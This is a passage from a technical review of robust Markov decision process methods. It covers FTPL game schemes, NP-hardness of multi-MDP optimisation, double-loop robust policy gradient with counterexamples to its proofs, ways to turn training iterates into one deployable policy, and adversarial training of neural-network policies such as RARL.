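The noise can even create a bad stopping point. For example, suppose environment 1 is the only environment, and the noise favours b by 0.1 in s₁ and by 0.2 in s₂. Both slopes at "always b" are then −0.1, so ascent stops there, although "always a" is better by 0.7 after subtracting the noise. Guha's proof multiplies the noise term by the mismatch ratio along with the advantages. That step is valid only for terms that cannot be negative, but the noise term can be negative.

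Lemma 5.4 is the same claim for the environment player's sum, and two further lemmas repeat the argument for optimistic FTPL and FTPL+. So there is no proof that gradient steps can serve as the oracle in any of the pairings with FTPL. Guha lists the need for gradient dominance as a limitation and notes that many objectives lack it, but presents the ordinary return with one parameter per action probability as an objective that has it.

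Even where dominance holds, the oracle needs many gradient steps in late rounds. A sum of t returns curves up to t times as sharply as one return, so the step size has to shrink by a factor of t, and the initial error can be t times as large. Guha's error bound for gradient steps, √(2D²K²Δ/(βN)), then grows in proportion to t. FTPL needs an error of order 1/√T on the whole sum, which by this bound takes on the order of T³ gradient steps in a late round. For 10,000 rounds, that is 10¹² steps, times constants. Guha gives the overall rate as 1/√T plus one over the square root of the number of gradient steps, which omits the second term's dependence on the length of the record.

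### How hard the summed problem is

The difficulty would remain even with a better optimiser. In *Learning in Multi-Player Stochastic Games*, Brown (2022) considers the problem of finding the one policy with the highest average reward over a list of MDPs that have the same states, actions and episode length but different transitions and rewards. For episodes of three or more steps, Brown proves that deciding whether any policy reaches a given average is NP-complete, and that guaranteeing any fixed fraction above 7/8 of the best average is NP-hard. These results allow the MDPs to have different starting states. If the MDPs all start in the same state, the results hold for four or more steps.

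The proof encodes formulas from the logic problem 3-SAT. A formula is a list of clauses, each naming three variables and a required value for each, and an assignment satisfies a clause if at least one of the three has its required value. Each variable becomes a state with two actions, "true" and "false". Each clause becomes an MDP that visits the clause's variables in turn and gives a reward of 1 as soon as an action matches the required value. A policy can earn an average reward of 1 across the MDPs exactly when some assignment satisfies the whole formula. The figure 7/8 is the expected average from choosing actions by coin toss, because three random values fail to satisfy a clause one time in eight.

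This encoding is correct for policies that depend only on the current state, as policies in robust MDPs usually do. Brown also allows the policy to depend on the step, and the published proof has a gap in that case. Some formulas in which each clause requires either three trues or three falses have no satisfying assignment, yet a policy that answers "true" at step 1 and "false" at step 2 earns 1 on every clause. One can restore NP-completeness by giving each variable a separate state for each step and adding clauses that force the copies to agree. It is less clear whether the 7/8 threshold still holds after this change.

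Brown then uses the result to prove a limit on learning. For any δ > 0, no rule with polynomial computation per round has total regret of order T^(1−δ) times a polynomial in the number of states, unless randomised algorithms can solve every problem in NP in polynomial time, which few researchers expect. The proof draws the environments at random from the list, so the opponent need not react to the learner. The repaired encoding is enough for this result, since in a long enough run such a rule's average regret would fall below the reward from a single clause.

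All the clause environments can belong to one (s,a)-rectangular set, such as the set of all kernels. Dynamic programming quickly finds the most robust policy for such a set. A single round of FTPL can therefore require solving a harder problem than the robust problem FTPL is meant to solve.

The obstacle is computing time rather than a lack of information. A 25-state grid with four actions has 4²⁵, or about 10¹⁵, deterministic policies. After 10,000 rounds, a learner that kept a multiplicative weight on each policy would have an average regret against the best of them of at most about 4 percent of the range of returns. However, it could not store that many weights.

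*Online Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Adversarially Chosen Transition Probability Distributions* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Bartlett and Szepesvári, 2013) extends this approach to a process that never restarts, where changing the policy has a lasting effect on the state. The learner keeps a weight on each policy and switches rarely. The regret bound assumes that under every policy and every permitted kernel, the difference between any two state distributions shrinks by a factor of e^(−1/τ) per step. If the adversary also fixes its choices in advance, total regret over T steps with N policies is at most (4 + 2τ²)√(T log N) + log N. With τ = 5 and the 10¹⁵ policies of the grid, the bound on average regret per step falls to 0.1 after about ten million steps.

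That version of the paper left open whether an efficient algorithm exists in general. According to Brown, the later published version showed that when episodes are about as long as the number of states, the problem is at least as hard as learning parities with noise, a standard hard problem in learning theory. Brown's result needs only the more common assumption about NP and holds for much shorter episodes.

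### Why training may avoid the worst cases

The environment player in Guha's scheme chooses kernels that hurt the current policy, not kernels that encode a formula. This can help a stuck policy. Suppose the record holds 100 copies of environment 2 and ascent starts from "always b". That policy earns nothing in environment 1, so the environment player keeps choosing environment 1. "Always a" has the higher total once there are more than 50 copies of environment 1, but ascent doesn't leave "always b" until there are more than 500. The escape depends on the tenth of episodes that start in s₂.

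Gradient ascent is also less likely to fail when the uncertainty set is small. If every policy visits each state about equally often in all the permitted environments, the single visitation distribution in Guha's proof is nearly right. A noise-free version of the lemma then holds with an added error proportional to the relative difference in visits times the mismatch ratio. In the example, the visits to s₂ under one policy differ tenfold between the environments. The small norm balls in Guha's grid world probably allow much less variation. Ascent is also easier if one kernel is the worst for most policies, because the sum is then close to a multiple of a single return.

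The uncertainty may also be limited to a few transitions. *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses* (Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and Mansour, 2026) studies episodes of H steps in which an adversary controls the transitions at Λ fixed steps, while the other transitions follow an unknown but constant kernel. The paper highlights the same difficulty as in Lemma 5.4, which is that a fixed policy no longer has a single visitation distribution because one adversarial step can change how often it reaches every later state.

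The solution is to split the visitation probability into two parts. The first is the probability of reaching a state and taking an action, given one possible outcome of the earlier adversarial steps. It depends on the policy but not on the episode. The second is the probability of that outcome, which depends on the episode but not on the policy. The return is linear in the first part.

In the two-state example, this amounts to replacing p and q with the probabilities of the four action pairs aa, ab, ba and bb. If episodes start in s₁, the expected return is the probability of aa in environment 1 and half the probability of bb in environment 2. The total is linear in these four probabilities, so gradient ascent cannot get stuck at a suboptimal policy. However, the policy has to remember its first action when it chooses the second.

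For S states, A actions and K episodes, total regret is then of order H·S^Λ·√(K·S·A^(Λ+1)), ignoring logarithmic factors and lower-order terms. The benchmark is strong because it includes policies that remember the whole episode. Each additional adversarial step multiplies the bound by S√A, which is 50 for the 25-state grid, and the running time is also exponential in Λ. If the adversarial steps are consecutive and the benchmark is the best policy without memory, a second algorithm reduces the dependence on S to S^(3/2) for any Λ, but Schlisselberg and colleagues do not know an efficient way to run it. A learner that isn't told which steps are adversarial incurs extra regret of order K^(2/3).

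These results would suit a robot whose dynamics are uncertain only at one or two known moments in a task. In Guha's grid world, every step is uncertain, so the exponential dependence on episode length reappears.

### Double-loop robust policy gradient

The main alternative drops the sum altogether. Wang and colleagues call their algorithm double-loop robust policy gradient (DRPG). They state it for costs, but in terms of returns each iteration goes as follows:

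1. The inner loop finds a kernel Wₜ that brings the return of πₜ within εₜ of its lowest possible value.
2. The outer loop takes one gradient step on the policy in Wₜ and projects the result back onto the set of valid action probabilities.
3. The tolerance shrinks by at least a factor of γ for the next iteration.

At the end, the algorithm outputs the policy with the best recorded return. In the repeated game, the policy player uses projected gradient steps and the environment player uses near-best responses. Wang and colleagues chose two nested loops because they are simple and work well in practice. Methods that alternate single gradient steps on both sides are faster but prone to oscillation.

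The proof treats training as ascent on the robust value itself instead of using regret. This value has kinks where the worst environment changes. In the earlier two-action example, where p is the probability of action 1, the robust value is the smaller of p and 2(1 − p). Its slope drops from 1 to −2 at the best policy, p = ⅔, and is never zero, so a small gradient cannot be used to identify a good policy.

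Wang and colleagues instead measure progress on a smoothed version of the robust value, the Moreau envelope. At a policy π, the envelope is the maximum, over all policies π′, of the robust value of π′ minus ‖π − π′‖²/(2λ). The size of its gradient is the distance from π to the maximizing π′, divided by λ. With λ = 0.1, the slope in the example is 1 at p = 0.5, falls to 0.67 at p = 0.6 and reaches zero at p = ⅔.

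Their Theorem 3.2 states that a policy's shortfall from the best robust value is at most a constant times the size of this gradient. The constant is C√(SA)/(1 − γ) plus a smaller term, where C is the largest ratio d(s)/μ(s) over all policies and permitted kernels, so every state needs a positive starting probability. Theorem 3.3 states that, with a step size of order 1/√T, the algorithm finds a policy within ε of the best in order 1/ε⁴ iterations. Both theorems are stated for every compact uncertainty set, rectangular or not, as long as the inner loop meets its tolerance.

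### Where the DRPG theorem holds

The claim for non-rectangular sets is false. At a kink, several kernels tie for worst, and the gradient of the envelope corresponds to a weighted mix of their gradients. Gradient dominance in each kernel means that some policy change would help under that kernel, but the helpful changes may conflict. The proof is meant to combine them by replacing every change in an action probability with the largest one. These changes multiply negative numbers, so the replacement lowers an expression that must increase for the proof to work.

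Two environments are enough for a counterexample. In the first, the episode starts in s₁, where action a gives a reward of 1 and action b leads to s₂. In s₂, a gives a reward of −2 and b gives 0. The second environment is the same with s₁ and s₂ exchanged. If the policy chooses a with probability p in s₁ and q in s₂, its returns in the two environments are p − 2q(1 − p) and q − 2p(1 − q). "Always a" therefore returns 1 in both environments, and "always b" returns 0. But if a policy near "always b" chooses a slightly more often in s₁, it loses about twice as much in the second environment as it gains in the first. Choosing a more often in s₂ has the same effect with the environments exchanged. DRPG started at "always b" therefore keeps moving back and forth within about one step of it. This still happens if each environment has a small probability of starting in its other state.

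The theorem would still fail if the set of kernels had to be convex. Let w be the weight on the first kernel in a mixture of the two. "Always a" then earns 1 − 6w(1 − w), which is negative near w = ½. Adding a part of the episode that the policy cannot influence and that gives a reward of 6w(1 − w) makes "always a" earn 1 for every w. Two uncertain transitions in a row can produce this reward. "Always b" still earns 0 at w = 0 and w = 1 and is still a trap. Li and colleagues guarantee that their actor-critic algorithm needs about 1/ε⁴ iterations on any convex set, but that guarantee cannot hold in this example either. Adding a small chance of jumping to a random state would meet their condition that every state can reach every other, and "always b" would still be a trap.

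For convex s-rectangular sets, one can repair the argument. Each state has the same value under all the worst kernels for a policy. At each state, the weighted mix of their gradients is a positive multiple of the gradient in one combined kernel, whose transition probabilities at that state are a suitable average of those in the worst kernels. The combined kernel belongs to the set because the set is a product of convex sets, and it is itself a worst kernel for the policy. If no change of policy helps in the combined kernel, the policy is optimal there. No other policy has a higher return in that kernel, so none has a higher worst-case return.

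The rule for picking the final policy also needs to change. The initial tolerance may be as large as √T, so the inner loop can return any kernel in the first iteration. In the same two-action example, suppose training starts from "always action 1" and the first kernel is w = 1. The recorded return is 1, higher than any policy can guarantee, so the algorithm may output this first policy, whose robust value is 0. Subtracting εₜ from each recorded return before comparing them fixes the problem with almost no downside, because the tolerances add up to at most ε₀/(1 − γ).

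### Rate, cost and experiments

At a rate of 1/ε⁴, reducing the error tenfold takes 10,000 times as many iterations, compared with 100 times as many at Guha's 1/√T. These counts aren't directly comparable, because one DRPG iteration contains a single policy step, whereas one of Guha's rounds contains an optimisation over the whole record. The constants in the DRPG bound are also very large. For 25 states, four actions, γ = 0.9 and uniformly distributed starts, with C at its largest possible value of 25, the theorem guarantees an error of 1 only after more than 10²⁸ iterations, when the largest possible total cost is 10. The theorem therefore shows that the method converges but is little help in deciding how long to run it.

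Because the tolerance shrinks, later iterations take more computation than early ones. At γ = 0.9, the tolerance after 100 iterations is about 38,000 times smaller than at the start. The number of projected gradient steps needed on the kernel is proportional to 1/εₜ², so it grows by a factor of about 1.4 billion. Dynamic programming needs only one extra pass per iteration, because each pass reduces the error by a factor of γ, the same factor by which the tolerance shrinks. The schedule is stricter than necessary, since the convergence proof uses only the sum of the tolerances. A constant tolerance of order 1/√T would be enough.

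Wang and colleagues tested DRPG on Garnet problems, which are randomly generated MDPs with a chosen number of states, actions and possible next states. They used three sizes, with both (s,a)-rectangular and s-rectangular sets, and solved 50 instances of each by DRPG and by robust dynamic programming. The difference between the two answers fell towards zero over the iterations. The repaired argument works for both kinds of set, so the results are consistent with it but do not test the wider claim.

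A second experiment modelled a retailer who stocks one product without knowing the distribution of demand. Here the inner loop adjusted a few parameters instead of every transition probability. The parameters tilt the estimated probabilities exponentially towards next states with certain features, a form modelled on the worst case in a relative-entropy ball. DRPG's policies had much lower worst-case costs than those of ordinary policy gradient at both step sizes tested. Wang and colleagues' proof that the inner loop finds the worst kernel does not cover this version, because it assumes a rectangular set and one parameter for each transition probability.

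Guha compared FTPL with DRPG on the grid world, using ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ balls of four sizes, and found very similar convergence curves. The faster rate claimed for FTPL gave no visible advantage. DRPG's policy update is much simpler because it does not optimise over the record of past environments.

In 2024, Wang, Ho and Petrik published a successor with Shaohang Xu, *Policy Gradient for Robust Markov Decision Processes*. It keeps the two loops and the shrinking tolerance but replaces the projected gradient step with a general mirror descent step. With relative entropy as the distance measure, this step becomes the multiplicative rule described earlier, which needs no projection. The paper also covers softmax policies, which compute action probabilities from unrestricted scores, and uses mirror steps to search for the worst kernel. According to Wang and colleagues, an earlier mirror descent method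 by other researchers was limited to (s,a)-rectangular sets and needed exact robust action values in every iteration.

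## Turning the sequence of policies into one that can be deployed

Training ends with T policies, and the regret inequality bounds only their average return in one fixed environment. Guha lists this as a limitation, because the method yields a series of policies that are robust when used together rather than one robust policy. A user can draw one at random for each episode, average them, or keep only the best or the last. A policy with memory can also reproduce the random draw.

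In the table, v* is the best robust value of any single policy, Reg_π and Reg_W are the average regrets, and α is the largest error in the environment player's searches.

| Output | Guaranteed robust value | Condition | Storage | Search needed to evaluate it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture | v* − Reg_π − Reg_W | Environment cannot react to the draw | T policies | Worst kernel for T policies together |
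| Policy with memory | Same as the mixture | Environment cannot react to earlier actions | T policies and T weights | Same as the mixture |
| Best iterate | v* − Reg_π − α | Environment player replies to each policy | One policy and its score | Worst kernel for each policy, already found in training |
| Averaged action probabilities | Same as the mixture | Return is concave in the policy | One running average | Worst kernel for one policy |
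| Last iterate | None in general | | One policy | Worst kernel for one policy |

### Drawing a policy for each episode

A mixture can be much more robust than any of the policies in it. In the two-action example, action 1 earns 1 with probability w and action 2 earns 2 with probability 1 − w. Suppose training produces "always action 1" in two thirds of the rounds and "always action 2" in the rest, the proportions that FTPL paired with FTPL+ eventually reaches. Each policy alone has a robust value of 0, because the first earns nothing when w = 0 and the second earns nothing when w = 1. The mixture takes action 1 with probability ⅔ and earns ⅔ on average for every w, which is the best possible robust value.

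If the environment can see which policy the user drew, the mixture earns nothing, but a single policy that takes action 1 with probability ⅔ would still earn ⅔. FTPL also earned nothing in training when the environment player saw its draws. *Adversaries in Online Learning Revisited* (Pokutta and Xu, 2021) calls an adversary with this knowledge anticipatory.

A human opponent might respond to which policy was drawn, though friction in a robot's joint cannot. Even if the draw is secret, the policy's first actions can reveal it. In the earlier example where a policy must succeed in two uncertain states in a row, an equal mixture of "always action 1" and "always action 2" earns ½ and separate coin tosses earn ¼, provided that w stays at 0 or 1 throughout the episode. If the environment can change w after seeing the first action, it can make the mixture fail in the second state every time, so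 the mixture earns 0 while separate coin tosses still earn ¼.

The guarantee also holds only on average over draws. In the two-action example with w = 0, the mixture earns 2 in a third of the episodes and nothing in the others. A user who draws once and keeps that policy has a two-in-three chance of never earning anything. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) makes the same objection to mixtures in safety-critical applications, where any policy in the mixture may badly violate a constraint.

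Storing the policies is seldom a serious problem. For a grid with 25 states and four actions, 10,000 policies take a million numbers, or about 8 megabytes. *Single Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Steinberger, 2019) stores the network from every iteration of a poker-playing algorithm and draws one at the start of each game. Each network has fewer than 100,000 parameters, so 25,000 of them fit in about 10 gigabytes. Playing a game this way takes no more computation than playing with a single network.

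Keeping only a random sample of the policies saves space but loses some robustness. In the two-action example, a random sample of 100 policies has a robust value of about 0.61 on average, because the sampled ratio is rarely exactly two to one. In Steinberger's experiments, performance also fell when the algorithm ran for too many iterations to store every network and kept only a random sample.

### Keeping the best policy

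By the earlier argument, if the environment player's best responses are exact, at least one policy has a robust value of at least v* − Reg_π. To extend this to inexact responses, let αₜ be the amount by which the return recorded in round t exceeds the robust value of πₜ. The average robust value is then the average recorded return A minus the average of the αₜ. Since A is at least v* − Reg_π whatever the environment player chooses, at least one policy has a robust value of at least v* − Reg_π minus the average of the αₜ.

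If the average shortfall from v* is ε, at least half of the policies have a shortfall of at most 2ε, since otherwise the average would be higher. Ten policies drawn at random therefore include one this good with a probability of at least 99.9 percent, so a user can examine a small sample thoroughly instead of checking the policy from every round.

Low regret for both players does not guarantee that any single policy in the sequence is robust. When FTPL plays against FTPL+ in the two-action example, both regrets go to zero, yet every policy has a robust value of 0. The αₜ are large because FTPL+ responds to the whole history of policies rather than to the current one. When FTPL plays against a best response, the αₜ are zero, but the method still fails because the policy player's regret stays near ⅔.

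If the environment player replies to a group of m draws, the best group can serve as the output. In the two-action example, a group of ten with six or seven copies of "always action 1" has a robust value of 0.6. The user then stores ten policies, which is more than one but far fewer than the full mixture requires.

With exact replies, the program can find the best policy without extra work by keeping the one with the highest recorded return so far and discarding the others. If every search error is at most α, the same rule gives a policy with a robust value of at least A − α, because its recorded return is at least A and its robust value is at most α below that return.

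A rare large error is more dangerous, as it is for the output rule of double-loop robust policy gradient. In the two-action example's cycle through p = 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, where p is the probability of action 1, correct searches record a return of at most 0.6. If one search at p = 0.5 returns w = 0 by mistake, it records a return of 1, and the rule selects that policy although its robust value is only 0.5. One such mistake in thousands of rounds is enough to cause this, but it would barely change the average of the αₜ.

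Selection also favours the most fragile policies. If the search returns the wrong end of the interval, it records the larger of p and 2(1 − p). This value is never below ⅔, the highest possible robust value, and it is greatest for the policies that depend most on w. For example, "always action 2" has a robust value of 0 but would be recorded as 2.

It helps to repeat the search from new starting points and to test the leading policies against kernels found in other rounds. In the example, any stored kernel with w = 1 would expose the mistake at p = 0.5. These tests can only lower an estimate that is too high, and they may still miss the worst case. A guarantee requires a lower bound on each policy's robust value, such as its robust value over the rectangular hull. The user should then select the policy with the highest bound.

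### Averaging the policies

Averaging the action probabilities in each state gives one policy that takes no more space than a single iterate. When the return is concave in the policy, the averaged policy earns at least as much as the mixture in every environment. Chen and colleagues prove the corresponding result for convex losses. They also show that averaging the predictions of several neural networks works in robust classification, because the usual losses are convex in the predictions, though not in the networks' weights.

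The return of an MDP need not be concave in the action probabilities. Grand-Clément gives a two-step task that pays 1 if the policy takes the same action twice and 0 otherwise. From the start, action a leads to state A and action b to state B. "Always a" and "always b" both earn 1, so a mixture that picks one of them at the start also earns 1. The averaged policy chooses each action with probability ½ in every state and earns only ½, because its second action matches its first only half the time.

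Averaging parameters can fail even when there is only one decision. Suppose a policy in the two-action example takes action 1 with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), and training gives θ = 10 twice and θ = −10 once. The mixture of these three policies has a robust value of almost exactly ⅔. Averaging their parameters instead gives θ = 3.33. That policy takes action 1 with probability 0.966 and has a robust value of only 0.07.

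A low-regret rule is still necessary when the payoff is linear. In the FTPL variant of Ben-Tal and colleagues' robust optimisation method, the solver sees the noise player's draw. Pokutta and Xu find a flaw in this variant, the same one as in Guha's main pairing but with the roles reversed. In their small example, the averaged solution never guarantees more than −0.2, although another permitted solution guarantees 0.

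### Weighting by visits

The plain average fails in the two-step task because it gives both policies equal weight in states that only one of them visits. The remedy is to weight each policy by how often it visits the state:

π̃(a|s) = Σₜ dₜ(s)πₜ(a|s) / Σₜ dₜ(s),

where dₜ is the visitation distribution of πₜ. In the task, only "always a" reaches state A, so the weighted policy always takes a there. It always takes b in B for the same reason. It still tosses a coin at the start, but its second action now matches its first and it earns 1.

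In *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures*, Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman (2022) prove that this construction works in general when the MDP is fixed. The weighted policy has the same discounted number of visits to every state-action pair as the mixture, so it earns the same return. It does not reproduce whole episodes. In one of their examples, the original policy takes an action exactly n times and then stops, while its memoryless counterpart stops after a random number of steps.

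For a robust MDP, the difficulty is that dₜ depends on the kernel. In the earlier example with two uncertain states in a row, suppose w can be anywhere between 0 and 1. "Always action 1" reaches the second state with probability w, and "always action 2" reaches it with probability 1 − w. The weighted policy must therefore take action 1 in the second state with probability w, but the user does not know w. A policy built for w = 0.9 earns 0.41 at that value, the same as the mixture. At w = 0.1 it earns only 0.09, while the mixture still earns 0.41.

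No other memoryless policy would always match the mixture either, since the best one guarantees only ¼ when w can be 0 or 1. The loss should be small when the permitted kernels all lead to similar state visits. In that case, a user can compute the weights from the estimated kernel and search for the environment where the resulting policy performs worst.

### Matching the mixture with memory

A policy that remembers the current episode can match the mixture without knowing the kernel. It works out how likely each stored policy would have been to take the actions so far, and weights their next choices accordingly. The probability that the mixture draws πᵢ and then produces the history s₀, a₀, …, sₜ is

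(1/T) · μ(s₀) · ∏ₖ πᵢ(aₖ|sₖ) W(sₖ₊₁|sₖ, aₖ),

where μ is the distribution of starting states and k runs from 0 to t − 1. The factors 1/T, μ and W are the same for every stored policy, so they cancel when the weights are rescaled to sum to one. The weight of πᵢ is therefore proportional to

cᵢ = ∏ₖ πᵢ(aₖ|sₖ),

and the probability of taking action a next is Σᵢ cᵢπᵢ(a|sₜ) / Σᵢ cᵢ. The history affects the weights only through the probabilities of the policy's own past actions.

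For example, suppose two stored policies take action 1 with probabilities 0.9 and 0.2 in every state. The combined policy starts with equal weights, so it first takes action 1 with probability 0.55. If it takes action 1, the weights become 0.82 and 0.18, and the probability of taking it again rises to 0.77. If the stored policies are instead "always action 1" and "always action 2", the first action shifts all the weight to the policy that takes it, so the combined policy repeats that action for the rest of the episode.

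This is an instance of Kuhn's theorem in game theory. *The complexity of computing a (quasi-)perfect equilibrium for an n-player extensive form game of perfect recall* (2014) states the version needed here: a player who remembers all their observations and actions can replace a random draw among strategies with one strategy that gives the same outcome probabilities against any opponent. Kuhn also proved that this memory is necessary in general, as *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (2026) notes. A memoryless policy does not meet this condition because it does not retain its own earlier actions.

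The policy with memory has no drawn policy that an opponent could discover by inspecting the program. It gives no extra protection against an opponent who watches its actions, because it is indistinguishable from the mixture by play alone, as Steinberger proves. It also requires more computation. If the program saves the weights between steps, it queries every stored network once per step, whereas the mixture queries only the network it drew.

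A program can avoid storing all the networks by training one more network to imitate the average strategy, as in *Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2018), but the imitation adds an approximation error. In Steinberger's tests on a small poker game, strategies from the stored networks lost less to a worst-case opponent than those from the imitating network.

### Keeping the last policy

Practitioners usually deploy the last policy, but it has the weakest guarantee. In the two-action example, the gradient of the return is 3w − 2 for the policy's parameter p and 3p − 2 for the environment's parameter w, so the direction in which each parameter moves depends only on the other's value. When p reaches its best value of ⅔, w is generally not at ⅔, so p keeps moving. Once p passes ⅔, the gradient for w changes sign, w reverses direction, and the cycle continues.

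Suppose both players start at 0.5 and take gradient steps of size 0.1, with the environment player moving second. The pair (p, w) then circles the point (⅔, ⅔) about once every 21 rounds without getting closer. The policy's p swings between about 0.41 and 0.92, so the last policy's robust value can be anything from about 0.16 to ⅔, depending on when training stops. If the players move simultaneously, the pair's distance from (⅔, ⅔) grows by 4 percent per round until the pair reaches the edge of the permitted range.

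A penalty that pulls both players towards a fixed point can stop the cycle. In the same example, one such penalty subtracts 0.15(p − ½)² from the policy player's objective and adds 0.15(w − ½)² to the function the environment player minimises. With the environment still moving second, the policy settles at p = 0.648, where its robust value is 0.018 below the best. In the long run, the players' distance from their resting point shrinks by about 3 percent per round. A weaker penalty would let the policy settle closer to p = ⅔, but more slowly.

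Researchers have proved several last-iterate results for constrained MDPs, where a policy maximises one expected reward while keeping others above set thresholds. The second player adjusts the penalties for missing the thresholds, while the kernel stays fixed. *ReLOAD* (2023) notes that the last iterates of such training have no guarantee in general. Two remedies are regularisation, as in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024), and optimistic gradient steps, as in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023). Lu and colleagues regularise both players and update the policy once per round. Their last policy comes within ε of the optimum after about 1/ε^3.5 policy gradient evaluations, ignoring logarithmic factors. Reducing the error tenfold therefore takes about 3,200 times as many evaluations.

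These proofs do not carry over directly to robust MDPs. With a fixed kernel, the return is linear in the visitation frequencies, and the set of possible frequencies never changes. In a robust MDP, every move by the environment player changes that set.

A user can still test the last policy after training. If the uncertainty set is rectangular, dynamic programming gives the exact robust value of any memoryless policy, so the user can compare the last policy, the averaged policy and a few randomly chosen iterates, and deploy the one with the highest robust value.

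## Using the scheme with neural networks and sampled experience

In the earlier sections, the policy was mostly a table of action probabilities, and its return could be computed exactly. A walking robot's joint angles and velocities vary continuously, so its policy is usually a neural network, and its return is estimated by running episodes in a simulator. The regret inequality still holds, but the earlier regret bounds rely on convex losses or an accurate optimisation oracle, and training a network by gradient steps generally provides neither.

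### What a network and sampled returns change

With a table, gradient ascent finds the best policy for one fixed environment because it can improve the action probabilities in every state at once. A network's weights affect the probabilities in all states, so a change that helps in one state may hurt in another, and training can stop at a poor policy. With a network, gradient ascent is therefore an unreliable optimisation oracle for FTPL, even when the record holds a single environment.

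Sampled returns are also noisy. The error of an average over n episodes shrinks as 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many episodes. This noise matters most when a program picks the worst of several environments. Suppose a policy's true return is 100 in each of ten environments, and each estimate has a standard error of 10. The lowest of the ten estimates is then about 85 on average, which is too low by about 15. Estimating the return again from new episodes in the chosen environment removes this bias.

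The environment player can take several forms:

- **Applied forces.** A second network reads the state and pushes the robot. If it could choose its push freely in each state, the resulting set of kernels would be s-rectangular, or (s,a)-rectangular if it also saw the policy's action. Any reinforcement learning algorithm can train this network, using the policy's reward with the sign reversed.
- **Simulator parameters.** The environment player sets quantities such as mass and friction for a whole episode. This links the transitions of different states, so the set is generally not rectangular, but there may be few enough parameters for a grid or many restarts.
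- **A learned dynamics model.** The environment player changes the predictions of a model fitted to data. It needs a limit on how far it can move them, since otherwise it can invent dynamics that the real system could never have.

### Robust adversarial reinforcement learning

In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots against an adversary network that applies forces to them. Their method, RARL, freezes the adversary and updates the policy several times, then freezes the policy and updates the adversary several times, and repeats. Before each update, it runs a batch of episodes with both networks. It updates both networks with trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), a policy gradient method that limits how much each update can change the policy. Each network has two hidden layers of 64 units.

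Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per task from different random starts, using 100 rounds for an inverted pendulum and 500 for four other tasks. With no disturbance, the best RARL policy for a two-legged walker reached a return of 5,854, compared with 5,418 for the best policy trained by TRPO alone. RARL also did better on a running task (5,444 against 5,093), but slightly worse on hopping and swimming. Its policies generally kept more of their return when the robot's mass or the friction changed, and when a new adversary was trained against the frozen policy.

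Pinto and colleagues expected these gains because an unexpected mass or friction acts on a robot much like an extra force. This is a hypothesis about particular robots, and the adversary may not be able to produce a heavier robot's transition kernel. A high worst-case return over forces therefore does not guarantee a high return when the robot's mass changes.

The RARL adversary has no guarantee on its regret. Like the policy, it learns by gradient updates. It starts each round from its previous weights and may be far from a best response.

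### One training loop, step by step

The following loop adds a warm-up, a pool of past environments and a final search to RARL's alternation:

1. **Train the policy alone.** *Risk Averse Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that a policy facing an adversary from the start could not obtain any reward, and therefore teaches it basic skills first.
2. **Update the policy.** Freeze the environment player, draw an environment from the pool for each episode, and take one or a few small gradient steps on the resulting batch.
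3. **Update the environment player.** Freeze the policy and take more steps than in the previous phase, or larger ones, to get closer to a best response. *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training* (2022) tests both one and three adversary updates per policy update. A survey, *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024), recommends giving the adversary more updates than the policy.
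4. **Store the new environment.** To keep the pool at M entries, add the environment from round t with probability M/t and delete a random entry to make room. Every past environment is then equally likely to be in the pool.
5. **Repeat steps 2 to 4**, saving the policy at regular intervals.
6. **Search for the worst case.** Freeze each candidate policy and train several new adversaries against it from different random weights. Run new episodes with the most damaging one to estimate the policy's return.

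The pool replaces FTPL's sum over all past environments. Sampling uniformly from the pool gives an unbiased estimate of the average gradient over the history, without running every past environment in every round. Storage is rarely a problem. For example, an adversary for the running robot has 17 inputs, six outputs and about 5,700 weights, so all 500 from a full training run fit in about 11 megabytes.

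A pool can also stop the policy from cycling. In the two-action example, gradient steps of size 0.1 against the latest best response made the probability of action 1 cycle through 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 instead of settling at ⅔. If each step uses the average gradient over all the environments so far, this probability stays between 0.65 and 0.68 from round 20 to round 30, and the range slowly narrows after that. The steps have to be small because a policy optimised fully against the pool would almost always commit to one action, as FTPL's draws did, and the next best response would then reduce its return to zero.

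Apart from sampling error, the final search gives only an upper bound on the policy's robust value, because all of its runs may miss the most damaging adversary. More restarts make that less likely.

Alternation also requires more training steps. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) uses the same two phases with an adversary that alters what the policy observes and is also trained by policy gradient. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) points out that such training takes twice as many steps as usual, and that earlier versions worked only with on-policy methods, which need new episodes after each update.

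### Sampling mixed strategies with Langevin dynamics

RARL searches for a single pair of networks. *Robust Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial training with Langevin Dynamics* (Kamalaruban, Huang and colleagues, 2020) instead searches for a mixed strategy for each player, which is a probability distribution over its network's weights. The expected return is linear in each distribution, and this removes the non-convexity. Mirror steps on the distributions would solve this game in principle, but they require infinite computation.

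The practical method draws approximate samples instead, using the same kind of noisy gradient steps as Li and colleagues' search for the worst kernel. The update for the policy's weights θ is

θ ← θ + η∇g + √(2η) · εξ,

where η is the step size, ε sets the amount of noise and ξ is a vector of standard Gaussian noise. The environment player's update subtracts the gradient instead. In each round, both players take K such steps against the other's frozen weights, then move part of the way towards a running average of their own samples.

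Kamalaruban and colleagues use a game to explain why noise is needed. The policy player chooses θ to maximise θ²ω² − θω, and the environment player chooses ω to minimise it. Both numbers lie between −2 and 2, and the equilibrium is at θ = ω = 0. The paper proves that plain gradient play with very small steps gets stuck where θω = 0.5 if it starts with θω above 0.5. For example, at θ = 1 and ω = 0.5, both gradients are zero and the policy player earns −0.25, the lowest possible payoff for this ω, while θ = −2 would earn 2. Noise can move the players away from such points.

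The paper also states that gradient play converges to the equilibrium when the players start less than 1 away from it. Its proof contradicts this by showing that θ² + ω² stays constant as the players move, so they circle the equilibrium at a fixed distance.

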